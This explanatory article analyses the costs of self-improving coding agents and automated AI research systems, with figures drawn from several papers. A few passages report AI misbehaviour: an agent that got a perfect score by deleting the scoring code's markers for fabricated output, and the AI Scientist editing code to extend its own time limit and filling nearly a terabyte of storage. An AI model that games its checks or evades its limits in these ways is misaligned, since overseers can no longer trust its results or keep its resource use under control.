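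The researchers also expect the method to become more accessible as models improve and computation gets cheaper. The leaderboard supports this for a fixed level of ability. An agent using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, solved 44% of the 50 tasks for $65, or $1.31 per task attempted. At that price, the first two stages of testing would cost about $3,700 instead of $16,600. The strongest models have not become cheaper in the same way. SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 72% but cost $9.28 per task, which would raise the same testing bill to about $26,000.

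Longer runs would add expense that the researchers' argument does not cover. Sakana AI, the Japanese company that developed the system with academic researchers, states in its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that such systems improve themselves more when they get more compute. The paper leaves open whether a longer run would keep producing gains. Another 80 iterations would probably cost more than the first 80, because they would start from agents that are more expensive to test.

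### What the $22,000 leaves out

The $22,000 covers one run on SWE-bench. The researchers repeated the experiment three times on Polyglot, but not on SWE-bench, where three runs would have cost about $66,000. Repeating the two reduced versions as well would have brought the total to $126,000. The cost therefore limited what the experiment could show about the method's reliability, and the single SWE-bench result could be lucky or unlucky.

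Even without repeat runs, the paper's experiments cost far more than $22,000. The reduced versions of the system add $20,000. Testing two agents, each with two other models on 200 tasks, took 800 attempts, which would cost about $4,700 at the usual price per attempt.

In an extra run of 150 iterations, the system tried to stop Claude from pretending to use tools and making up their output. Each agent tried only three tasks, for a total of 450 attempts costing about $2,600. Together with the main run, these experiments cost roughly $49,000, not counting the Polyglot work, the edits in the extra run, or the preliminary tests.

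The bill leaves out the human work of checking the agents, which nobody has priced. In the extra run, one agent got a perfect score after only two edits by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect made-up output. The researchers had to read the agent's changes to find this out. They also checked logs and edits by hand in the main experiments, because the diagnosis prompt includes the task's hidden tests and an agent could have used them to copy answers into its code. They found no sign of that.

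The cost appendix also doesn't list the cost of the computers that ran the agents' code and benchmark tests for two weeks. That cost is probably small next to the API charges. Zhang and colleagues have published their code and the logs of all model outputs from the experiments, so another group could replace much of this estimate with a token count.

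## Have later self-rewriting agents cost less?

Reported costs for later experiments are lower than the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000. A 2026 system cost about $13,000 per run on SWE-bench, and another group spent about $5,000 in total on runs of three methods. Most of the saving comes from cheaper models and smaller test budgets. There is little evidence that the newer search methods need less money to reach a given score, because researchers usually compare the methods' scores after the same number of tests.

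### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents that score well on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues argue that this often picks the wrong agents, since a high scorer may have weak offspring while a mediocre agent starts a line that keeps improving. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

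clade score = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

Suppose each agent takes 20 tests. Agent A passed 12, but its two children passed 4 and 5, so its clade score is 21/60, or 35%. Agent B passed 8, but its two children passed 13 and 15, so its clade score is 36/60, or 60%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to pick A as the next parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to pick B.

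The choice is partly random. For each agent, the system draws a number from a probability distribution that centres near the clade score and narrows as results come in. The agent with the highest draw writes the next child. An agent with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest draw. As the budget runs down, the system narrows all the distributions, so it increasingly picks the agents with the highest clade scores.

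When the system tests an agent instead of adding one, it picks one by a similar draw based on each agent's own results, so an agent that fails its first few tasks rarely gets many more. It adds a new agent only when the number of agents so far is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of tests run. After 800 tests, the limit is about 55 agents (800^0.6), an average of about 15 tests each.

To check the idea, Wang and colleagues measured how well each method's score for an agent correlated with the best result among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, with more weight given to estimates based on more tests, the correlation was 0.78 for the clade score, 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Without the weighting, the clade score's lead was much smaller, with correlations of 0.51, 0.44 and 0.41. On Polyglot, the clade score led clearly with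 or without the weighting.

### What the CPU-hours leave out

Wang and colleagues then gave each method up to 800 task attempts on each benchmark, with the same starting agent and the same models.

| Method | SWE-bench subset: score | CPU-hours | Polyglot subset: score | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | failed after 360 attempts | 25.4% | 572 |
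| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The score differences are small enough that chance could easily have produced them. On the SWE-bench subset, 56.7% against 53.3% means 34 tasks solved against 32, and the lead on Polyglot is also about two exercises.

The large difference in CPU-hours mostly reflects scheduling. The Huxley-Gödel Machine starts a new job on a processor as soon as the last one finishes, whereas the older methods make a child and finish testing it before starting the next. The Darwin Gödel Machine used almost twice as many CPU-hours on Polyglot as on SWE-bench, although Polyglot exercises are shorter, which suggests that its processors were idle much of the time.

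The CPU-hours also exclude model calls, which may have cost more for the newer method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the edits and the cheaper GPT-5 mini was used for the test attempts. With 800 attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine makes about 55 agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine would make about 22, if as many of its agents broke as in the original run. Suppose an edit uses as many tokens as a test attempt, and GPT-5 costs five times as much per token as GPT-5 mini, as it did at OpenAI's 2025 list prices. Model calls would then cost as much as 800 + 55 × 5 = 1,075 test attempts for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 800 + 22 × 5 = 910 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's API bill would be about 18% higher, even though it used 58% fewer CPU-hours.

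The paper's appendix gives one dollar figure, approximately $5,000 for the experimental results "including all three methods". The six runs in the table made 4,360 attempts, so if the money covers only those, each attempt cost about $1.15, including edits. If it also covers a longer run of 8,000 attempts by Wang and colleagues, the average falls to about 40 cents. Either figure is far below the $5.83 per attempt in the original Darwin Gödel Machine run. However, the older method's cost per attempt fell just as much here, because it used the same cheap models. At $1.15 an attempt, its two runs would have cost about $1,840 together.

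The longer run used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and started from a stronger agent, with a time limit of five hours per task instead of one. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, a gain of 41 tasks. The search chose its agents using those same tasks, so some of the gain may be luck. On 207 tasks the search had never used, from a related benchmark called SWE-bench Lite, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, a gain of 11 tasks. SWE-agent, which people designed, solved 39.6% of those 207 tasks with the same model, one task fewer than the evolved agent.

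Wang and colleagues give no separate price for this run. It would have cost $3,200 at 40 cents an attempt, $9,200 at $1.15, and about $47,000 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's price per attempt.

### Agents that share what they learn

In all of these systems, an edit draws mainly on the history of one line of agents, so a useful tool that appears in one branch may never reach the others. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets branches share their experience. At each step, the system picks two parents and gives both a shared record of their past edits, a failed task from each, and the logs and test results for those tasks. Each parent then writes one child.

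The system chooses the parents with the highest value of

score × √novelty

where novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets that its four most similar rivals solve. The square root keeps novelty from outweighing performance.

Weng and colleagues estimate the cost of a full run at about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot. They also list what it costs to test one agent on 60 tasks:

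| Model | 60 SWE-bench tasks | 60 Polyglot exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $370 | $60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $120 | $20 |

These prices explain the total cost of a SWE-bench run, which makes 60 agents, the first 40 with Haiku and the last 20 with Sonnet. If every agent were tested on 60 tasks, the run would cost 40 × $120 + 20 × $370 = $12,200. With Sonnet throughout, it would cost 60 × $370 = $22,200, almost exactly the cost of the original Darwin Gödel Machine run. So the saving came from using a cheaper model for the first two thirds of the search. The price of a 60-task test with a Sonnet model rose slightly, from $350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $370.

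Testing on Polyglot had become more expensive. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 60-exercise test cost $5 with o3-mini, while the same number cost $60 with Sonnet 4.5, or $1 an exercise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost only 8 cents an exercise with the Aider agent, so the increase probably comes from agents taking many more steps per exercise.

The two best agents go on to attempt all 500 SWE-bench tasks, which would cost about $6,200 at Sonnet's price. The $13,000 estimate leaves little money for this. Either it excludes these runs, or the savings from agents that failed their first 10 tasks were enough to cover them.

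Weng and colleagues also ran a version of the older Darwin Gödel Machine that made the same number of agents as the group method, with the same models and at about the same cost. They report scores on SWE-bench Verified of 71.0% for the group method and 56.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. If both scores are right, the group method gained about 14 points without costing much more.

The two scores may come from different sets of tasks, though. A score of 56.7% matches 34 out of 60 tasks but no whole number out of 500, while 71.0% matches 355 out of 500 but no whole number out of 60. It is safer to compare the third-best agent from each run, because both of those scores fit 60 tasks. The group method's third-best agent solved 63.3% (38 tasks) and the older method's solved 48.3% (29 tasks). That nine-task gap is still good evidence for sharing, and much stronger than the Huxley-Gödel Machine's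 two-task lead.

Sharing also helped agents recover when the researchers put bugs into their code. Repairs took 1.4 steps on average with the group method and 5 with the older method. The saving in money is probably smaller, because each step of the group method makes two agents, so a repair would take 2.8 new agents on average, compared with 5.

### An open-weight model on rented or borrowed GPUs

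*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search but changes the evidence the agent sees before each edit. The older method shows the agent a log of one failed task, while the new one usually shows it two logs, either from the same agent on two tasks or from two agents on the same task. A flaw that appears in both of an agent's logs is more likely to be a general weakness. If another agent solved the task, comparing the logs may show what the failing agent lacks. The logs come from earlier tests, so collecting them takes no extra attempts.

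The agents run on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. Each run included 24 edits and 200 task attempts, a quarter as many attempts as in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

| | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 68.3% | 50.8% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 78.3% | 93.2% |
| Time for the Mendel run, on eight H100s | 96 hours | 40 hours |

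The starting agent solved 68.3% of its sample before any edits, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had solved 50% of a different sample after a $22,000 search. The newer base model, which is free to download, made a larger difference than that entire search.

Liu and colleagues list their hardware but not its cost. If all eight Nvidia H100 GPUs were busy or reserved throughout, the SWE-bench run took about 769 GPU-hours and the Polyglot run about 321. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the runs would have cost about $1,920 and $800. The researchers used publicly funded computing centres in Germany, so they may have paid much less.

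Those totals are low because the runs were short. The SWE-bench run cost about $9.60 per attempt, more than the $5.83 for the Darwin Gödel Machine with a commercial model, probably because the GPUs were underused. In a set of Polyglot comparison runs, only two workers ran at a time, and eight H100s can serve many more. An API provider fills its hardware with requests from other customers, but a group that reserves its own machines pays for the idle capacity. Running more attempts in parallel would probably lower the cost of each one considerably.

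A bigger model didn't help. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model specialised for programming, the Mendel run took 148 hours and the score rose only from 33.3% to 41.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that this model writes code well but is worse at working out why an agent failed. (The appendix text gives the smaller model's result as 61.7%, but the results tables give 78.3%.)

It is unclear how much the new kinds of edit contributed. On SWE-bench, the lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine is three tasks out of 60. The lead on Polyglot is far larger, and the best agent went on to solve 210 of the full 225 exercises. But in one comparison, a version without comparisons between agents reached 74.6%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has neither new kind of edit, reached 77.9%. If both kinds help, removing one should not lower the score more than removing both. Differences of several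 points between runs are therefore probably noise, and the researchers say that the expense limited how many independent runs they could report.

The agents still worked with other models, which is the most useful result for anyone with a small budget. Liu and colleagues took the agent from the SWE-bench run and replaced Qwen with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without any further search. It scored 75.0% on the 60 tasks, compared with 45.0% for the starting agent with the same model. A group could therefore search with a cheap model and pay for an expensive one only when it uses the finished agent. The Polyglot agent also raised the score on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, from 16.7% to 26.7%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent lowered it to 13.3%, so a gain on a cheap benchmark doesn't always carry over.

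### Making the editing procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed prompt for the step that proposes edits to the agent. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let the agent rewrite that step. This matters most outside programming, because an agent that gets better at coding may also get better at editing itself, but there is no reason to expect the same of one that gets better at reviewing papers.

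The change saved nothing on coding. With the same models and 80 iterations, the median score on the 50 Polyglot exercises that guided the search rose from 14% to 34%, compared with 38% for the original system. On a task of predicting whether conferences had accepted papers, the new system reached 71%. The original scored 0% unmodified and 59% after the researchers rewrote its prompt for the task by hand. The difference between 71% and 59% is not statistically significant, so the clearest benefit is that people don't have to rewrite the prompt themselves.

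The editing skill also transferred to a new task. Agents evolved in searches on paper review and robotics could produce better graders of olympiad mathematics, whereas the initial agent produced almost no improvement in 50 iterations. If this holds more widely, one expensive search could make several later ones cheaper.

Zhang and colleagues report only token use, about 83.6 million tokens for a run of 100 iterations on paper review and robotics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the edits and GPT-4o reviewed the papers. At the providers' list prices, the run would cost about $225 if every token were input and about $1,000 if every token were output. The actual cost is probably near the lower end, because agents usually use many more input tokens than output tokens.

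The estimate is probably too low. It allows 5,000 tokens per paper, which is short for the full text of a conference paper, and the evolved reviewers work through several stages. It also leaves out the simulator's computation, which uses no tokens. Each robotics test trains a simulated robot with the agent's reward function (the formula that scores the robot's behaviour), and this happens six times for every agent that passes the first stage.

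Even so, the cheap tests let the researchers run each of five methods five times and report how much the results varied, which the $22,000 run did not allow.

### Predicting which edits deserve a test

One way to save money is to reject bad edits before testing them. Darzi and colleagues tried to predict an edit's value from its text. An embedding model turns the edit into 1,536 numbers, which a random projection reduces to eight. A linear formula combines these with the parent's score to predict the edit's value. The agent proposes eight edits at each step, and the system tests the one with the highest predicted value.

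To collect training data for the formula, each run first makes 96 practice edits and tests each with 64 graded attempts. Those 6,144 attempts are 66% of the 9,280 in a Polyglot run and 72% of the 8,496 in a run on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems. The search itself then has only 24 steps, while the version of the Huxley-Gödel search with the same number of attempts has 144 or 176. A formula that worked for many runs would spread the practice attempts over all of them, but Darzi and colleagues fit a new one every time.

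The predictions are also weak. Their rank correlation with the measured results was between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

| Final score on unseen problems | Huxley-Gödel selection | Predicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Polyglot, GPT-4o | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.0% | 65.2% |

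Prediction leads in all four rows, but by small margins. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the average difference over twelve paired runs is 1.92 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.87 to 4.70, so the data are compatible with either a useful gain or a slight loss. If the true difference is about 1.9 points, the interval would exclude zero only after roughly 25 runs of each method.

The comparison isn't quite even. Both methods get the same number of graded attempts, but the predicting method writes at least 288 edits per run (96 for practice and eight at each of 24 steps), twice as many as its rival writes on Polyglot. The rival also uses only part of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's design. It picks parents by the success of their clades, but it tests every child on the full set of 48 or 64 problems at once. It therefore can't stop testing a child after a few failures, which is the part of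 the original design most likely to save money.

### When most of the work is measurement

An agent can improve on the tasks that guide its edits without getting better at anything else. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) measured this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games whose rules the player has to discover. Each model wrote a harness (another word for scaffold) through which it could play, saw the results on five games, and revised the harness twice. The researchers then tested every version on 20 other games. They repeated the experiment three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, for a total of 27 separate runs.

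After two revisions, the average score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 8.42 points on the five games but by only 2.80 on the other 20 (95% interval −1.44 to 7.35). Some of the revised programs cost less to run but played worse, so lower running costs didn't prove progress either.

Measuring the results took far more play than making the revisions. The study tested 81 versions on 25 games each, for a total of 2,025 evaluations. Only 270 of them (two versions in each of 27 lines, on five games) gave a model feedback for a revision, and the other 87% measured the results. Even 2,025 evaluations were too few to settle the question. The study could reliably detect an average change of about 6.5 points, but detecting one of 2.8 points would take roughly five times as many lines, or about 145.

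Lehmann and Vahdati also found an improvement that required no additional games. The models always replaced the old program with the new one. Keeping whichever version did best on the five games would have raised the gain on the other 20 to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. The researchers devised this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

AIDE², another system from 2026, uses a stricter check. According to Darzi and colleagues, it keeps a self-rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. This should filter out edits that help only on the visible tasks. The evaluation also adds to the cost of every edit that reaches it, so it saves money only if the bad edits it removes would have wasted more than the evaluations cost.

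### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Each group kept something equal between the methods it compared, but none of them matched the total bill directly.

| Comparison | Same for each method | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Graded attempts, models, starting agent | Number of edits |
| Weng and colleagues | Number of agents, models | Length of the record behind each edit |
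| Liu and colleagues | Graded attempts, number of edits, model | Tokens per attempt and per edit |
| Zhang and colleagues, *Hyperagents* | Number of iterations | Tokens per iteration |
| Darzi and colleagues | Graded attempts | Number of edits |

A fair comparison would give each method the same budget, use the same price list, and count every model call, including those for rejected edits, practice edits and failed attempts. Liu and colleagues come closest, since they hold the number of attempts and edits constant and show that each kind of step uses a similar number of tokens. Groups with their own GPUs could instead give each method the same number of GPU-hours on the same hardware, with equally good scheduling.

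The base models and the starting agent also have to match. Changing the model can shift the starting score more than a whole search does, and some of the rise in Weng and colleagues' runs must come from the switch from Haiku to Sonnet two thirds of the way through. Time limits have to match too, because a slow agent fails more tasks with a one-hour limit than with a five-hour limit.

The final test should give every method the same tasks, none of them used in the search. It would also help to record scores at several levels of spending. A method that spends two thirds of its budget on practice edits will score poorly early and may do better later, so comparing scores at only one level of spending can favour either method. Recording several would let readers compare how much each method spent to reach the same score, such as 60%, which is what "costs less" should mean.

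Repeated runs are the main expense. Detecting a difference as small as the one in Darzi and colleagues' experiment takes about 25 runs per method. If results on other benchmarks vary as much between runs, comparing two methods at Weng and colleagues' prices would cost about $75,000 on Polyglot and $650,000 on SWE-bench. Detecting a difference twice as large would take only about a quarter as many runs, and the Polyglot comparison would cost roughly $19,000, less than the original Darwin Gödel Machine run.

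## What does an automated research paper or project cost?

By 2024, an AI system could write a complete machine-learning paper for about $15 in API costs. A usable paper costs much more, because most attempts fail or contain errors and people have to work out which ones. Including labour and discarded work, the cost per usable paper was about $210 in one small experiment and probably between $3,000 and $5,000 in another, which had a stricter test of "usable".

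### How the AI Scientist writes a paper

The AI Scientist, built by Sakana AI and academic researchers, covers every step from the idea to the finished paper. In the first version, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe in *The AI Scientist*, a person supplies a template. This is a small working program that trains a model on a standard task, with some plotting code and a blank paper layout. The system then goes through four steps:

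1. A language model proposes ideas, reading its earlier ideas before each new one. It searches a database of published papers and drops ideas that are too similar to existing work.
2. Aider, the coding agent from the Polyglot leaderboard, changes the template and runs up to five experiments, planning each one after it sees the last result. If the code crashes or takes too long, Aider gets up to four more tries.
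3. Aider writes the paper section by section from its notes and plots, then adds citations.
4. An automated reviewer, which is another language model with a conference's reviewing guidelines, scores the paper.

The experiments were cheap because Lu and colleagues kept them small to save computation. One template trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare, which takes a few minutes. Another trains a tiny network to place points on a plane in simple shapes, such as a circle or a dinosaur. Experiments this small can't properly test an idea that only matters for large models.

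Time limits also keep the cost down if they are enforced. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Scientist sometimes tried to extend its time limit by editing the code instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it saved a copy of the model after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Like the Self-Taught Optimizer, the AI Scientist needs limits that its own code can't change.

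### What the $15 leaves out

Yamada and colleagues ran the template-based version on three templates with each of four models, starting from about 50 ideas per run. They put the cost at roughly $10 to $15 per paper, but their totals give a wider range:

| Model | Ideas | Finished papers | Reported cost of three runs | Cost per finished paper | Mean review score, by template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
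| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 81 | $750 | $9.26 | 2.9 to 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 43 | $900 | $20.93 | 2.6 to 2.8 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 79 | $30 | $0.38 | 2.6 to 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 66 | $360 | $5.45 | 1.1 to 1.3 |

GPT-4o cost about 20% more per idea than Claude but more than twice as much per paper, because trouble with the typesetting language LaTeX left most of its papers unfinished. DeepSeek Coder's papers scored about the same as GPT-4o's for less than a fiftieth of the price. None of the average scores is high. The researchers treat a 4 as borderline for a workshop, which is a smaller meeting attached to a conference and has a lower bar for papers.

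These costs seem to exclude hardware. Each run took about 12 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours, and the $10 total for a DeepSeek run is too little to cover that. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier for the Mendel Gödel Machine, the hardware adds $240 to each run. This raises the cost of a paper from $9 to about $18 with Claude, and from 38 cents to about $9.50 with DeepSeek. When the model is cheap enough, GPUs account for nearly all of the cost, even for experiments this small.

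### The version without a template

A later version writes its own starting code. It searches through a tree of experiments in four stages: getting a prototype to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing components to see which ones matter. Each node holds the code and results of one attempt at an experiment, which can run for up to an hour. The best node from one stage becomes the starting point for the next.

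SourcePulse's *AI-Scientist-v2 by SakanaAI*, a third-party guide to the published code, puts AI Scientist-v2's experiments at around $15 to $20 per run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another third-party guide, repo-hoangyell's *AI Scientist-v2*, gives the same range and adds about $5 for the write-up and a few dollars for generating ideas. That brings the API cost to about $25 per paper, though both guides' figures are second-hand. A paper takes several hours, with a limit of 15, so renting a single GPU at $2.50 an hour could add up to $37.50.

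Spending more on the search seems to produce better papers. Yamada and colleagues gave the last two stages a total of 4, 8, 16 or 32 nodes, and the automated reviewer's scores rose with the number of nodes. In the workshop experiment described below, a run could use 57 nodes. If those 57 nodes cost $15 to $20, each costs about 30 cents, and going from 4 nodes to 32 adds less than $10. But they generated only six papers at each budget, all from the same three ideas, and no human reviewers scored them.

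The researchers also submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The researchers then withdrew the successful paper, as they had planned for any that passed.

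This was a fairly low bar, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. The researchers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. The successful paper also had a serious flaw. About 57% of its test examples may also have been in its training data, because the system drew both sets at random without checking for duplicates.

People chose which papers to submit, though they did not edit them:

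| Paper | Ideas to choose from | Experiment attempts | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization (above the bar) | 25, shared with the next paper | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | 25, shared with the paper above | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 |

At the guides' prices, 30 experiment attempts cost $450 to $600 and 37 write-ups cost $185. With about $10 for ideas, the total is roughly $650 to $800. That is at least $215 for each paper submitted, or about nine times the price of a single run.

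Yamada and colleagues point out that the same three papers would have existed without people selecting which ideas to pursue, but at a greater total cost. Each chosen idea received an average of 10 experiment attempts and 12 write-ups. Giving all 161 ideas the same treatment would have produced nearly 2,000 manuscripts, from which someone would still have had to pick three. It would also have cost about $34,000 to $42,000 in API fees, so selecting ideas first saved tens of thousands of dollars.

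### An independent test

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tried the template-based version on a problem of their own, reducing the energy that recommender systems use. Their template predicted film ratings with a simple algorithm that runs on an ordinary processor. They supplied two ideas, and the system added ten more using GPT-4o.

Five of the twelve ideas failed because the system couldn't fix errors in its code. The other seven became manuscripts, at a total API cost of $42, or $6 each. An undergraduate did most of the human work, spending about 5 hours on installation and 15 on the template. Supplying ideas and checking the results took about 10 more hours. Beel and colleagues leave out the installation and report 25 hours in total, or about 3.5 hours per manuscript.

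The manuscripts were poor. Four of the seven contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment was supposed to compare four values of a setting but used the same value every time. One manuscript presented a cut in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as a gain in energy efficiency, although memory use went up. The system also labelled all twelve ideas as new, including several well-known techniques.

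Its automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven. But it also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted, so its verdict is weaker evidence than it seems. The automated reviewer also missed the most serious faults that Beel and colleagues found.

Beel and colleagues estimate that a student would need 20 to 40 hours to write a paper of similar quality, and an experienced researcher 10 to 20. By that estimate, the system is 3 to 11 times faster than a person if every manuscript counts as a success. If only the three manuscripts without wrong numbers count, the human time spent using the system rises to over 8 hours per paper, close to the low estimate for an experienced researcher.

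### The cost of a usable paper

A fairer price includes labour and divides by the papers worth keeping:

cost per usable paper = (API cost + hardware + hours of human work × hourly pay) / usable papers

If a student's time costs $20 an hour, the 30 hours in the test by Beel and colleagues, including installation, cost $600, and the API adds $42. The researchers in the workshop experiment don't report their hours, but *The AI Scientist-v2*, an earlier paper on the same system, describes checking the outputs as time-intensive. As a guess, suppose a researcher's time costs $50 an hour, and they spend two minutes on each idea, an hour on the code from each experiment attempt and half an hour on each manuscript. That comes to about 54 hours, or $2,700.

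| | Beel and colleagues | Workshop experiment |
|---|---|---|
| API cost | $42 | $650 to $800 |
| Hardware | Not counted | $0 to $1,125 (up to 15 hours on one GPU per attempt) |
| Human work | $600 | $2,700 (a guess) |
| Total | $642 | About $3,350 to $4,600 |
| Cost per manuscript | $92 for each of 7 | $90 to $125 for each of 37 |
| Usable papers | 3 with no wrong numbers found | 1 above the workshop's bar |
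| Cost per usable paper | $214 | About $3,350 to $4,600 |

The cost per manuscript is similar in both columns, so the large gap in the last row comes mainly from what counts as usable. Beel and colleagues think all seven of their manuscripts would probably be rejected by a reputable conference. By that standard they had no usable papers, so a cost per usable paper can't be calculated. The workshop figure is also based on only one success in three submissions, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 90%.

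Labour makes up most of the cost in both cases. In the test by Beel and colleagues, the API accounts for less than 7% of the total, so even a free model would save little. Reusing the template would save much more. If a second batch needed only the 10 hours spent on ideas and checking, and produced as many usable papers, it would cost $242, or about $80 per usable paper.

The system can still be cheaper than a person. At $20 an hour, a student writing a similar paper would cost $400 to $800. The saving depends on whether someone can tell the three sound manuscripts from the four bad ones without redoing the experiments.

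An automated reviewer could take over some of the checking, but current ones accept too many bad papers. On conference papers from 2017 to 2024, the one that Yamada and colleagues use accepted 83% of the papers that people had accepted and 45% of those that people had rejected. If 10 out of 100 manuscripts were good, it would accept about 8 of them, along with about 40 bad ones. That would halve the number of papers left to check, but five out of six of those would still be bad. Human referees also disagree a lot, and this reviewer matched conference decisions about as well as a second human committee did. But it was built to imitate human referees, and finding an invented number in a manuscript requires looking at the code and the logs.

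### Newer systems and their prices

*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises papers written by people. The system takes a paper, its code and its reviews, then runs new experiments, rewrites the text and sends the result to an AI reviewer, for five rounds in all. Revising one paper costs about $65, mostly for API calls, and takes nine hours on one GPU. Thirty papers took about $2,000 and 270 GPU-hours. The researchers wanted a larger test, but 100 papers would have required about $6,500 and 900 GPU-hours, which was beyond their budget.

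The study compared three sources of feedback, and the $2,000 matches the cost of running only one of them on all 30 papers. If the other two were also run on all 30, the full comparison cost about $6,000.

According to a separate automated reviewer from Stanford, the number of papers scoring at least 6 rose from 3 to 19, at about $120 for each extra paper. However, this counts the best of each paper's revisions, and scores moved up and down between rounds. In the ten papers for which Vats and colleagues print their own reviewer's scores, the average rose from 5.3 for the originals to 6.6 for the best revisions, but only to 5.8 for the last revisions. Some of the apparent improvement therefore comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores.

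The system fixed 128 of 150 weaknesses in experiments and presentation, but only 2 of 18 in the ideas. Each fix cost $15 on average. The $65 cost is low partly because people had already come up with the idea and written the code and the first draft.

*Running a whole project.* *AI-Supervisor* (Long, 2026) describes a system that searches the literature for unsolved problems, develops a method and writes a paper. Long estimates that a run costs $8 to $16 with Qwen-72B, an open-weight model, and $50 to $100 with a frontier model. About 60% of the Qwen-72B estimate is for reading papers and looking for gaps in them.

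These figures are less certain than the AI Scientist's. Long's seven experiments cost about $80 in total, and one of them covered 27 research tasks. At $8 or more each, 27 full runs would have cost at least $216, so the experiments must have tested only parts of the process. The estimates also assume no GPU, although the design includes reproducing five published methods, which would often need one. Long lists running a model locally at about $0, which leaves out the computer and the electricity.

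Long also reports that Agent Laboratory, a system that develops a person's idea, costs $2.33 per run with GPT-4o and $13.10 with o1-preview. Automated reviewers gave its papers 6.1 out of 10, but human reviewers gave them 3.8. This gap is another reason to doubt costs per paper that rely on automated scores.

Kosmos, which Edison Scientific sells by the run, analyses a dataset that the user supplies, mostly in fields such as biology and materials science. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that a run lasts up to 12 hours, reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code. Edison Scientific set the launch price at $200 per run in *Announcing Kosmos* and called it heavily discounted. The company's page *Get Edison* offered early subscribers 650 credits a month for $200. A run used 200 credits, so a subscriber who spent them all paid about $62 per run. The company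 later announced in *Building AI Native Biopharma* that it would stop offering this subscription. The company's own cost per run could be higher or lower than these prices.

Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that one run did about six months of their work, but checking its output is again a large extra cost. Independent experts examined 102 statements from three reports and found 79.4% accurate, but only 57.9% of those that combined results into an interpretation. A run produces three or four reports, so it might contain 100 to 140 such statements. At ten minutes per statement and $50 an hour, checking them all would cost about $850 to $1,150, several times the price of the run.

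All of these prices also exclude the work of building the systems. Sakana AI says the AI Scientist took a year and a half to reach its 2026 publication in *Nature*.

### Do any of these systems improve themselves?

All of these systems use earlier results in some way, but what they improve is mostly the current project:

| System | What it carries forward | What changes as a result |
|---|---|---|
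| AI Scientist, with template | Finished ideas and their review scores | Later ideas in the same run |
| AI Scientist, without template | The best experiment from each stage | The rest of the same project |
| AppliedScientist | Earlier drafts, results and reviews | The next draft of the same paper |
| AI-Supervisor | A database of methods, results and open problems | Later projects |
| Kosmos | A shared record of findings | Later steps of the same run |

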